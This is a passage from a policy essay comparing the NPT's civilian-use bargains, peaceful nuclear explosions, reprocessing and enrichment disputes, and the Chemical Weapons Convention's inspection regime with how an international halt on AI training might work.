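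In the condition for joining, H > M + C + R, Article IV kept C small and the inspection rules limited R. Both also reduced H, the harm a state could expect the treaty to avert, because they left its neighbours closer to a bomb. The bargain was probably still worth making, since a stricter treaty without West Germany, Italy and Japan would have had little political value. But later governments had to deal with countries, including Iran, that wanted the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle.

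### An Article IV for AI

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could promise so much to civilian industry because it mostly restricted things that industry did not need, such as nuclear explosives. A halt on AI training would restrict work that AI companies do for business, since they train larger models in order to sell them.

A halt could still borrow some of the treaty's promises.

| Promise in the nuclear regime | Possible equivalent under an AI halt | Main difficulty |
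|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use without discrimination | A right to run existing models and train smaller ones | It would not cover the larger models that companies want next |
| Exchange of equipment, materials and information | Access to existing models and chips for countries that lack them | Some models or research may be dangerous to share |
| Inspection that protects industry | Limits on inspectors' time, with sensitive code examined on site | Training code may reveal much more than a weight of plutonium |
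| Freedom in everything short of an explosion | No equivalent for training above the limit | A halt exists to stop that training |

The first promise would matter to companies with products on the market, and the second to countries that have no large AI model of their own. The third would require changes to MIRI's draft. Under that draft, Washington and Beijing would see everything the technical body learns, whereas the IAEA may not share such information with other states.

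The fourth promise mattered most to West Germany, Japan and Italy, and governments could not make it under an AI halt. An agreement that let companies train any model they liked and banned only harmful uses would not be a halt.

A nuclear treaty more like a halt to AI development would have let countries build as many reactors as they wanted of the kinds available in 1968, but banned better reactors and new methods of enrichment. Customers would have kept their electricity, and the industry could have grown for years. It is hard to imagine the three governments signing such a treaty, given how hard they fought for enrichment alone.

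An AI halt might offer them a promise about what happens afterwards, which the nuclear treaty did not need. Members could agree in advance that everyone will be allowed to resume training at the same time and under the same limits. This would not recover the income lost during the halt, but it would ease some of the fear of falling behind. Countries that started with smaller models would still be behind when training resumed, unless the leaders also agreed to share some of what they had.

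## When limits reached civilian nuclear explosions, reprocessing and enrichment

Article IV protected civilian nuclear work in general, but governments have also tried to stop particular forms of it: blasting with nuclear explosives, reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, and enriching uranium. Even when done for peaceful purposes, this work gives the people doing it a bomb, the material for one, or the means of making that material. Stopping the weapons work therefore meant stopping the civilian work too, as it would under an AI halt.

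### Explosives for canals and gas wells

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission approved Project Plowshare, a programme to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions. By the end of 1958 the physicist Edward Teller, who directed the laboratory in charge, had a long list of plans, including harbours and a canal in Alaska, oil from tar sands, artificial aquifers and mining (Nevada National Security Site, 2023).

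Nuclear explosives were attractive because they are compact. Shaker notes that a 25-kiloton device fits down a borehole less than a metre wide, whereas the equivalent amount of TNT would fill a cavity 30 metres across. In 1964 the commission expected to charge about $600,000 for a 2-megaton explosive, and large explosives cost much less per kiloton than small ones.

The most ambitious plan was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. The 1962 Sedan test in Nevada moved 12 million tons of earth with a 104-kiloton explosion. A route through Panama would have needed about 250 explosions. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the predicted fallout covered 16,000 square kilometres, about half the area of Belgium, and everyone living there would have had to leave.

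Extracting natural gas looked more practical. An underground explosion could shatter dense rock and let trapped gas flow to a well. Companies took this seriously enough to pay 40% of the cost of the first gas experiment and 84% of the second, Shaker reports. The first, called Gasbuggy, took place in New Mexico in 1967. *The Plowshare Program*, from LLNL, the laboratory Teller had directed, says Gasbuggy increased gas production six to eight times, although the gas was of poor quality.

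### A ban with compensation

A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Goldschmidt writes that by the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators agreed that they could not technically distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban therefore covers both. Inspection would not have helped, because a country with a lawful stock of peaceful explosives would already have bombs.

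The ban came while both superpowers were spending heavily on peaceful explosions and advertising their benefits. As compensation, Article V promised non-nuclear members a share in those benefits without discrimination. They would be charged as little as possible for the explosives and nothing for research and development. An earlier draft had mentioned the idea only in its preamble, and Shaker credits Mexico with the leading role in making it an article.

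Non-nuclear countries would thus give up the explosives but could still have the canals, which kept C, the forgone civilian value, small in theory. An AI agreement could similarly let a few supervised laboratories train larger models for everyone, but this would limit who trains them rather than halt the training.

No country ever received an explosion under Article V. Between 1970 and 1975 a committee and many conferences discussed the law, technology and safety of such explosions. Egypt suggested channelling Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a low-lying part of its western desert, to generate electricity as it fell. By 1980 Goldschmidt was calling the clause a dead letter.

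### What became of the explosions

The United States ran 27 Plowshare tests between December 1961 and May 1973, some with several detonations, according to OSTI's *Plowshare Program*. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts twelve field experiments. Only three of these were industrial trials, all for gas. Most of the other Plowshare tests, outside the field experiments, developed special explosives or tried to create new heavy elements.

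Excavation was the first part of the programme to end. The commission studying the canal delivered its final report in 1970, while the public was becoming more worried about contamination. *Summary of U.S. PNE experience* concludes that the programme never demonstrated that large-scale excavation was technically or economically feasible.

The gas work also disappointed its backers. By 1974 they had invested about $82 million, and the Nevada National Security Site cites an estimate that 25 years of production would recover only 15–40% of that investment. Nordyke says that the radiation dose to the public would have been less than 1% of the natural background, but that Americans would not accept any radioactivity in a product. Companies would also have had to blast hundreds of wells over several decades. Plowshare's annual budget fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to $1 million in 1977.

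The Soviet programme was much larger. Nordyke counts 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988, for some 13 applications. More than half created storage cavities in underground salt or sent shock waves through the earth so that geologists could map its deep structure. Others stimulated oil fields or closed runaway gas wells. The programme ended in 1989 under Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing.

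India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a nuclear device underground on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear experiment. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Indian scientists presented their results at an IAEA meeting on peaceful explosions the next year, but foreign governments mostly regarded the device as a bomb. In 1998 India openly tested nuclear weapons.

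### Whether the commercial case had to fail first

The United States did stop its civilian nuclear explosions after they had failed commercially. Plowshare, the program that ran them, was already losing money and public support when its tests stopped, more than twenty years before governments agreed to ban all nuclear explosions.

But non-nuclear countries accepted their ban much earlier. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, less than seven months after Gasbuggy and more than two years before the canal commission reported. Governments could still reasonably expect the technology to be valuable. However, few of them could have built an explosive, and Article V promised them a share in the benefits.

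The Soviet Union gave up nuclear explosions that its industries were using. It probably lost little, because engineers can make storage caverns by dissolving salt with water and can do most seismic work with ordinary explosives. Restraint therefore sometimes came before the technology had failed, but no government had to give up a large and profitable market, whereas AI companies already have one.

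Even this weak commercial case caused trouble when governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s. Russia had early reservations about a complete ban on peaceful explosions, according to the Acronym Institute. China wanted the treaty to leave them possible. *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (United Nations, 1996) reports that on 6 June 1996 China accepted a temporary ban that a later conference could reconsider. Canada told the Conference on Disarmament that it did not agree with the concept of peaceful nuclear explosions.

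The treaty bans every nuclear explosion. Members may hold a review conference every ten years after it enters into force. If any member asks, the conference must consider allowing peaceful underground nuclear explosions. Allowing them would require an amendment that precludes military benefits, and there is no foreseeable way to do that, according to the American analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII*. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

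The review clause allowed China to accept the ban without renouncing peaceful explosions forever. Such a clause poses little risk to a ban when hardly anyone is waiting to use it. If an AI halt had one, companies would have good reason to lobby for the review from the first day.

### A reactor's yearly plutonium

Reprocessing had a stronger economic case. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium and leftover uranium, which can go into new fuel. Planners in the 1970s expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would run short. They hoped to use the plutonium in breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume and could in principle extract dozens of times more energy from the same uranium. The 1973 oil crisis made this especially attractive to countries with little fuel of their own.

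A large reactor, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, discharges about 25 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which roughly 1% is plutonium:

25,000 kg × 0.01 = 250 kg

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. One reactor produces 250 kg of plutonium a year, or about 31 significant quantities. The used fuel's intense radiation makes the plutonium very difficult to steal or use until reprocessing separates it from the fuel.

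A plant that handles 800 tonnes of fuel a year, the output of 32 such reactors, separates about 8,000 kg of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. If the plant's measurements are uncertain by 1%, inspectors can't account for 80 kg a year by weighing alone, enough for about ten bombs. They also use cameras and seals, and a gap in the accounts doesn't mean anyone has taken plutonium. But even if the accounts were perfect, the treaty would still allow a dangerous stockpile.

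### Who stopped reprocessing

India's test changed American policy. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable, and asked other countries not to export reprocessing or enrichment plants for at least three years. His successor, Jimmy Carter, deferred American commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977. A nearly finished private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened.

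Carter hoped other countries would follow. He also proposed the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large technical study that ran from 1977 to 1980. It found no technical way to make civilian fuel production safe from misuse, but it did not recommend abandoning reprocessing, so governments that wanted to continue could cite it in support.

*Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014) reconstructs the dispute mainly from German archives. In 1977, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, insisted that discussions start from energy needs and not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carter said he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain or West Germany, but weeks later he sent Congress a bill that would force countries to renegotiate nuclear agreements or lose American supplies.

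| Country | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial reprocessing at home | Its reactors and its enrichment business |
| France | Exports of reprocessing plants, including one promised to Pakistan | Its own plants, which also served foreign customers |
| West Germany | New exports of reprocessing plants from June 1977 | The sale to Brazil and its plans for a plant at home |
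| Japan | Unrestricted use of its first plant, which needed American consent | The plant itself, after a compromise in 1977 |
| Britain | No major part of its programme | Its existing business and a new plant that Parliament approved in 1978 |

The United States gave up the most at home but had the least to lose. It had its own uranium and a strong position in enrichment, whereas Japan had almost no domestic fuel and Europe was still recovering from the oil crisis. Japan would have lost much more expected value than the United States under the same ban. Later events also suggest that the American loss was small. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but the number of reactors grew more slowly than planners had expected, uranium stayed cheap, and commercial reprocessing did not restart.

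French officials realised that reprocessing foreign customers' fuel in France would earn more than selling plants that made those customers independent. By late October 1977 the French foreign ministry had decided to stop the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Non-proliferation was probably part of the motive, since a senior French official told the Germans that commercial concerns must always come second. But the decision also protected an industry that France intended to keep. West Germany's electricity companies abandoned their country's planned reprocessing plant in 1989 and sent their fuel to France and Britain.

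### The German sale to Brazil

West Germany had more at stake in exports. In June 1975 it agreed to supply Brazil with reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. According to Hilfrich, no developing country had bought a complete fuel cycle before. The sale, worth 12 billion marks, was West Germany's largest export contract up to that time. Brazil had first approached the American company Westinghouse, but the US government would not let it sell the sensitive technology.

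Peter Hermes, the German foreign ministry's chief negotiator, said domestic customers accounted for only 40% of the nuclear industry's business. In March 1977, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt showed the visiting American secretary of state how many jobs West Germany would lose and said this mattered a great deal to him personally.

American officials accepted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the sale, but objected that safeguards would cover only the German-built plants, so Brazil, which had not joined the treaty, could use what it learned to build others in secret. German ministers replied that their country had a right to sell under Article IV and a duty to honour its contracts. They also pointed out that a special agreement with the IAEA would bring meaningful inspection to Brazil for the first time. West Germany's own disarmament ambassador, Hellmuth Roth, called it "self-delusion"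 to think that the sale served non-proliferation. His memorandum sat in the foreign ministry until officials shelved it as no longer urgent.

Hermes also suspected, without proof, that American companies would step in if West Germany withdrew, so restraint seemed likely to benefit a competitor. The Americans offered Brazil a guaranteed supply of enriched uranium so that it would not need its own plants. Hermes answered that recent American deliveries had been late and that the offer would take business from Urenco. Brazil's foreign minister thought the offer would leave his country permanently dependent.

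Schmidt briefly held back the blueprints to avoid confronting Carter with an accomplished fact. He then approved their delivery and specified that they arrive before Carter's April announcement. In June 1977 his government renounced further exports of reprocessing plants but exempted the Brazilian contract. It also quietly dropped plans for a similar sale to Iran.

This episode is strong evidence that civilian income can lead a government to resist limits. The sale gave West Germany no weapons, so M was close to zero, yet its government resisted the country that guaranteed its security. National pride strengthened this resistance. Schmidt complained that he would lose face with parliament and industry if he gave way, and his foreign minister told the Americans that West Germany would be more flexible if the pressure were less visible.

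The sale was worth much less than either side had expected. Brazil finished only one of the German reactors, which started up in 2000, and never built the reprocessing plant. Meanwhile, its armed forces developed enrichment in a separate programme outside IAEA safeguards, so the American worry was reasonable even though Brazil never built a bomb. Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998.

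### Most of the work is done at reactor grade

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If F kilograms of feed become P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

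and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. With waste at 0.3%, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 units of work. Most of that work happens at low enrichment.

| Enrichment reached | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 4%, typical reactor fuel | 74% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

A country with enough reactor fuel has done about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. An inspector can easily measure whether a plant is enriching uranium to 4% or 90%, but can't tell whether its owner will later decide to switch from one to the other.

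Countries that want nuclear electricity don't need their own enrichment plants if they can rely on buying fuel. To help guarantee supplies, Russia set up a reserve at Angarsk in 2010, and the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017. The IAEA bank received 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in 2019, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A reserve of this size can help a country if a supplier cuts off its supply for political reasons, but it can't replace the commercial market or remove the objection Brazil raised in the 1970s.

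The United Arab Emirates accepted the bargain in a 2009 agreement with the United States, promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. It then bought four reactors from South Korea. The last began commercial operation in 2024, and together they can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The country gave up little by making the promise because it had no enrichment industry and could buy fuel abroad. The agreement also lets it seek new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. Saudi Arabia has long resisted making the same promise.

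### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. It argues that Article IV gives it the right to enrich and that foreign suppliers are unreliable. It has some reason to distrust them, because in the 1970s it invested in a French enrichment plant that never delivered the fuel it expected. But its only operating nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel, so making its own has little commercial value now. Iran seems to have persisted more for independence, prestige and the option of building a bomb than for income.

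A 2015 agreement with six powers allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, but for 15 years only to 3.67% and with a stockpile of no more than 300 kg. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of 60% enriched uranium in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. That stockpile contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after a little more enrichment, counting 25 kg (the IAEA's "significant quantity") for each.

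The dispute dominated the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years, which met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. Iran's representative said that the United States and Israel had begun a second war against his country on 28 February. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), earlier drafts of the final document covered at length both Iran's breaches of its safeguards obligations and the attacks. Negotiators reduced this to a single paragraph, which included the statement that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons.

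*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected the reference and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

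Other disagreements also contributed, including those over Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant and the slow pace of nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) argues that a review conference could never have settled the dispute over Iran's nuclear work and that the dispute needs sustained diplomacy elsewhere.

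The sentence that Iran rejected concerned weapons, which the treaty already forbids it to have, so the failure is poor evidence that civilian value prevents agreement. It is better evidence of what can happen when a treaty allows work that brings a country close to a bomb. The American representative told the conference that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Article IV sets no maximum level of enrichment, so governments have had to negotiate one separately. They agreed limits with Iran in 2015, but the United States withdrew less than three years later.

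## How the Chemical Weapons Convention works inside a large industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies quantities, unlike Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chemical industry handles poisons and their ingredients by the tonne to make plastics, medicines and ink, and no government would have closed it down. The convention therefore leaves nearly all of this work lawful, and inspectors check some of it.

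### A ban defined by purpose

The convention's general purpose criterion, set out in Article II, defines any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

The convention lists four groups of permitted purposes. The broadest covers industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work. Governments may also use toxic chemicals to develop protection against chemical weapons, for example by testing gas masks. Armed forces may use them in ways that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as in rocket fuel, and police may use them for law enforcement, including riot control.

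The condition about types and quantities matters because anyone can claim a peaceful intention. A medical purpose is believable for a hospital with a few grams of nitrogen mustard, one of the earliest cancer drugs, but not for an army depot with ten tonnes of it.

A rule about purposes also covers chemicals that nobody thought to list. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the convention. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Chemists once studied epibatidine as a painkiller but gave up because a safe dose was too hard to control. It is on none of the convention's lists, but the Director-General replied that any toxic chemical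 is a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

The same substance can be lawful for one use and unlawful for another. By the end of 2024, 137 countries had declared stocks of riot control agents, mostly tear gas, according to OPCW (2025). Police may use these agents, but soldiers may not use them as a method of warfare. OPCW experts have confirmed that several samples from battlefields in Ukraine contained one of them, CS.

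### Three schedules and a fourth category

Inspectors can't observe what a chemical is intended for, so the convention also has lists and quantities that they can check. The three lists, called schedules, are roughly graded by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare, according to UK government guidance for companies (2016). A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment is versatile enough to make other chemicals.

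| Category | Examples | Declare above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent | 100 grams for most laboratories | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol and other precursors with modest commercial uses | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
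| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures come from the convention's Verification Annex, which FAS reproduces in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. *Thresholds*, from India's national authority (NACWC), gives the inspection thresholds for the last two categories.

Even Schedule 1 chemicals have civilian users. Food laboratories, for example, need saxitoxin to test shellfish for poison. A country may hold up to a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that a member may transfer them only to another member, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. At first members had to give 30 days' notice before sending even a trace of saxitoxin abroad, but they later dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic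 shipments of up to 5 milligrams.

The convention's inspectors face machines that have both civilian and military uses, but they can also compare what went into a plant with what came out, which is easier than judging what a machine is for. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany tried to separate ordinary machinery from machinery for making arms across 7,000 factories, many of which could serve either purpose. Vaynman and Volpe cite Rheinmetall in their appendix as a firm that produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

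### A plant that makes thiodiglycol

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in inks and textile dyes. It is also a direct precursor of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and Iraq imported it in the 1980s to make the agent. It belongs to the part of Schedule 2 with thresholds of 1 and 10 tonnes.

A factory that makes 5 tonnes of the chemical a year for an ink company must declare its production, but inspectors will not make routine visits. Its government tells the OPCW who owns the plant, which building the plant is in, how much it can make, how much it made and where the product went. If possible, the declaration also names the type of final product. The government files a report on the past year by the end of March and a forecast for the next year by the beginning of November.

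Now suppose the factory plans to make 15 tonnes in 2027. The rule counts expected production for the next calendar year, so the forecast due in autumn 2026 puts the site on the inspection list before the extra production begins. The rule also counts production in the previous three calendar years, so if output falls back to 5 tonnes in 2028, the site stays on the list until the end of 2030.

On the first visit, inspectors assess how dangerous the site could be, considering how toxic the chemicals are, how much the factory stores and how easily someone could convert it to make weapons. The government and the OPCW then have 90 days to agree in writing on how often later inspections will happen and how they will work, unless both think an agreement is unnecessary.

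At a factory that makes thiodiglycol, inspectors try to confirm that the plant makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that production matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted any thiodiglycol. They can trace the process from the delivery of ingredients through pipes and valves to storage and waste, check the records, and take samples.

The company may make 15 tonnes or 1,500, and it may improve its process whenever it likes. Members may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, so the company can't sell to countries outside the convention. Because the convention has 193 members, this rules out customers in only four countries.

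The thresholds leave a gap, since 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol is enough to make a militarily useful amount of mustard agent. Inspectors would normally visit a plant handling that amount only if another member demanded a challenge inspection, and no member has ever requested one.

### What inspectors may see

The host country gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 2 site. The inspection lasts no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and a site can have at most two routine inspections a year. FAS lists the outside of the reaction vessels, but not the inside, among the places for inspection. For Schedule 3 and other plants, the host country gets five days' notice and the inspection lasts one day.

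There is also a limit on how many inspections a country can receive each year in these last two categories. If it has declared N such sites, the maximum is

3 + 0.05 × N, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 100 sites can receive up to 8 inspections. The limit reaches 20 at 340 sites and then stops rising, so the largest chemical industries get the fewest inspections for their size.

If inspectors want to see more of a Schedule 2 site than the declared plant, and no written agreement covers this, managed access rules apply. These rules, written for challenge inspections, let the host negotiate how inspectors see sensitive areas. Staff may lock away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening them all, or limit a chemical test to showing whether listed chemicals are present. A host that withholds something must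 make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

At the thiodiglycol factory, for example, the manager could cover a control panel that shows the temperature and pressure of a valuable process. The inspectors could instead test the waste for traces of mustard agent, to check whether the factory had made any without learning the details of the process.

The OPCW also has to protect what inspectors learn. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave, and its analytical software has a "blinded" setting that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention. But holding many companies' information in one place makes the OPCW a target for cyberattacks. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign.

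Some protections weaken verification. American law forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These rules reassure American companies, but they make it harder for outsiders to confirm a suspicious result, and they give other governments an excuse to impose the same limits.

### How often inspectors come

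According to the OPCW, 80 countries had 5,502 declarable industrial sites at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were large enough for routine inspection. Inspectors visited 200 sites that year and made another 200 inspections across 39 countries in 2025. The last column of the table below divides the number of sites by the number of 2025 inspections to give the average time between visits.

| Category | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2025 | Average time between visits |
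|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

The OPCW made 241 inspections a year before the pandemic, during which the number fell to about 80. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March 2026 that insecurity and travel costs might prevent it from completing that year's inspections.

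The 2024 inspections left no unresolved doubts about compliance, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention and 108 found declarations that needed more information. Inspectors took samples at only six sites. Members also declared 807 shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold in 2023, and for 567 of them the exporter's and importer's figures didn't match. Many of these differences may be bookkeeping errors, but they could also hide a diversion.

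Governments are often late with their annual declarations as well. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 72 countries filed their 2025 declarations by the 31 March 2026 deadline. For the 2024 declarations, 76 countries met the deadline, and the total had risen to 101 a year later.

The burden on most companies is therefore small. The average inspection in 2024 took about 11 inspector-days, and most sites will wait decades for one. Governments do much of the routine work. Britain's national authority, for example, contacts about 350 organisations a year for information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Companies accept the burden partly because it is so small, but a regime this light could also miss careful cheating.

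### How industry came to support the treaty

In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty with short-notice inspections, and American chemical companies had good reason to worry. An inspector might learn how a company made its products, or a newspaper might report the visit as if the company were under suspicion. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large American producers, decided to help write the rules instead of fighting them.

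These companies had reasons to support a ban. They earned almost nothing from chemical weapons, and Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and on its own Kurdish population had embarrassed the firms whose products Iraq had used. A treaty negotiated with industry's help would also be more predictable than new national restrictions after each scandal.

In September 1989 Australia hosted a meeting in Canberra between officials from more than 60 countries and representatives of chemical companies. The companies declared that they opposed chemical weapons and offered to help governments reach a worldwide ban. This public commitment made it harder for governments to use industry's objections as a reason to delay, though the companies still wanted their secrets protected.

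Trial inspections showed what that protection would require. From 1988, more than a dozen countries tested inspection methods at their own chemical plants and military sites. In 1989 American officials tried them at an Akzo plant in West Virginia. Britain practised challenge inspections at some of its most secret military sites, which did much to develop managed access. The trials let companies argue about particular rooms, records and samples, and let inspectors learn which ones they needed.

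The convention opened for signature in January 1993, but the United States Senate took more than four years to approve it. The ban on trade with nonmembers gave American producers another reason to support it, because they would lose foreign customers for Schedule 2 chemicals after three years if the United States stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that this could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. Opponents disputed the figure, which was about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports.

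In the condition for joining, H > M + C + R, civilian value favoured membership, because American producers stood to lose more income if the United States stayed outside the treaty than if it joined. The trade measures in the Montreal Protocol worked similarly.

The aerospace companies' association disagreed, fearing that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets. Its members had no chemical exports to lose, but their factories might still face challenge inspections. Three former defence secretaries also opposed the treaty, arguing that the most dangerous countries would stay out or cheat.

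The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed and five days before the treaty entered into force. Industry's support surely helped, especially with Republicans who might have seen inspections as another burden on business. But Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and prominent retired generals backed the treaty. The United States had already decided not to keep the weapons it was giving up, so M was close to zero.

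### Why drug companies refused

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has almost the same rule about purposes. Its members may not hold germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but nobody inspects members to check. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits, partly modelled on the chemical treaty. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

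American drug companies had opposed routine visits throughout. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference between the two industries to how many secrets each had to protect. This matters when inspectors take samples. They can test a chemical sample for mustard agent, but a sample from a biotechnology plant may contain a living microbe that took a company years to develop, and anyone who takes a little of it can grow more.

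The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and wouldn't catch cheats. The second objection was serious. A small sample of a pathogen can grow into a large stock, so thresholds in tonnes are much less useful for microbes than for chemicals such as thiodiglycol, and technicians can clean a fermenter before inspectors arrive.

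Commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because European governments had large drug industries of their own and still supported the draft. American officials also wanted to protect secret biodefence research, some of which newspapers revealed two months later. Several developing countries wanted to use the protocol to weaken the Australia Group's export controls, and the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms treaties in general.

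When senators doubted the chemical treaty, the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for it. The biological weapons protocol lacked that support because the American drug industry had no comparable exports at risk and opposed it. Complying would have sacrificed almost no civilian value, since no company would have had to withdraw a drug or stop developing a better one, but the threat of exposure alone was enough to make companies resist.

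### Chlorine in Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ordinary industry to use toxic chemicals, and this has done harm in Syria, where chlorine has been used as a weapon. Chlorine was the first gas that an army used to kill on a large scale, when Germany released it at Ypres in 1915. Because cities disinfect their water with it and factories use it to make plastics, it is not on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals, and companies do not have to declare it.

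Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. From 2014 its air force dropped industrial chlorine cylinders on opposition-held areas. One attack, at Douma in April 2018, killed 43 people.

Dropping chlorine cylinders as weapons in Syria was plainly illegal under the general purpose criterion, but investigators could establish what had happened only afterwards. In January 2026 the OPCW published its findings on an attack on Kafr Zeita more than nine years earlier. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system, injuring 35 people and affecting dozens more. An earlier OPCW mission had identified the weapon as an industrial chlorine cylinder.

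A stricter treaty could have required countries to declare chlorine and let inspectors count it. Inspectors would then have had to cover many waterworks, and a government at war could still have hidden the few cylinders it needed. Banning chlorine would probably have killed far more people through dirty water than the attacks did. The carve-out was worth keeping, but it left members to rely on investigation and punishment, and neither stopped the attacks while the old government remained in power.

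Syria also broke the parts of the treaty that had no exception. It used sarin again in 2017, and OPCW experts have resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they found in its declarations. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. More than 100 sites may have been connected to the programme. Some of the treaty's failure in Syria was therefore due to ordinary cheating, which a narrower list of permitted purposes would not have prevented.

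The convention's permission to use toxic chemicals for law enforcement has caused a different kind of harm. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an opioid aerosol into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held hundreds of hostages, and the chemical killed more than 120 of them. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, and the convention's members did not decide until 2021 that using such aerosols is inconsistent with that purpose.

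### A permitted purpose for AI

An AI agreement could copy the general purpose criterion. Governments could prohibit training a model unless the developer intended it for business, science or another peaceful purpose, and the types and quantities of data and computing fitted that purpose. This might work for specialised systems. A company that wants software to read X-rays has no obvious need for as much computing as a frontier model uses, so it would have to explain an unusually large training run.

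For general-purpose models, the test would exclude almost nothing. Developers train these models to do as many kinds of work as possible, and more computing power usually makes them better at it. So a developer could truthfully say that even the largest training run in history had a commercial purpose.

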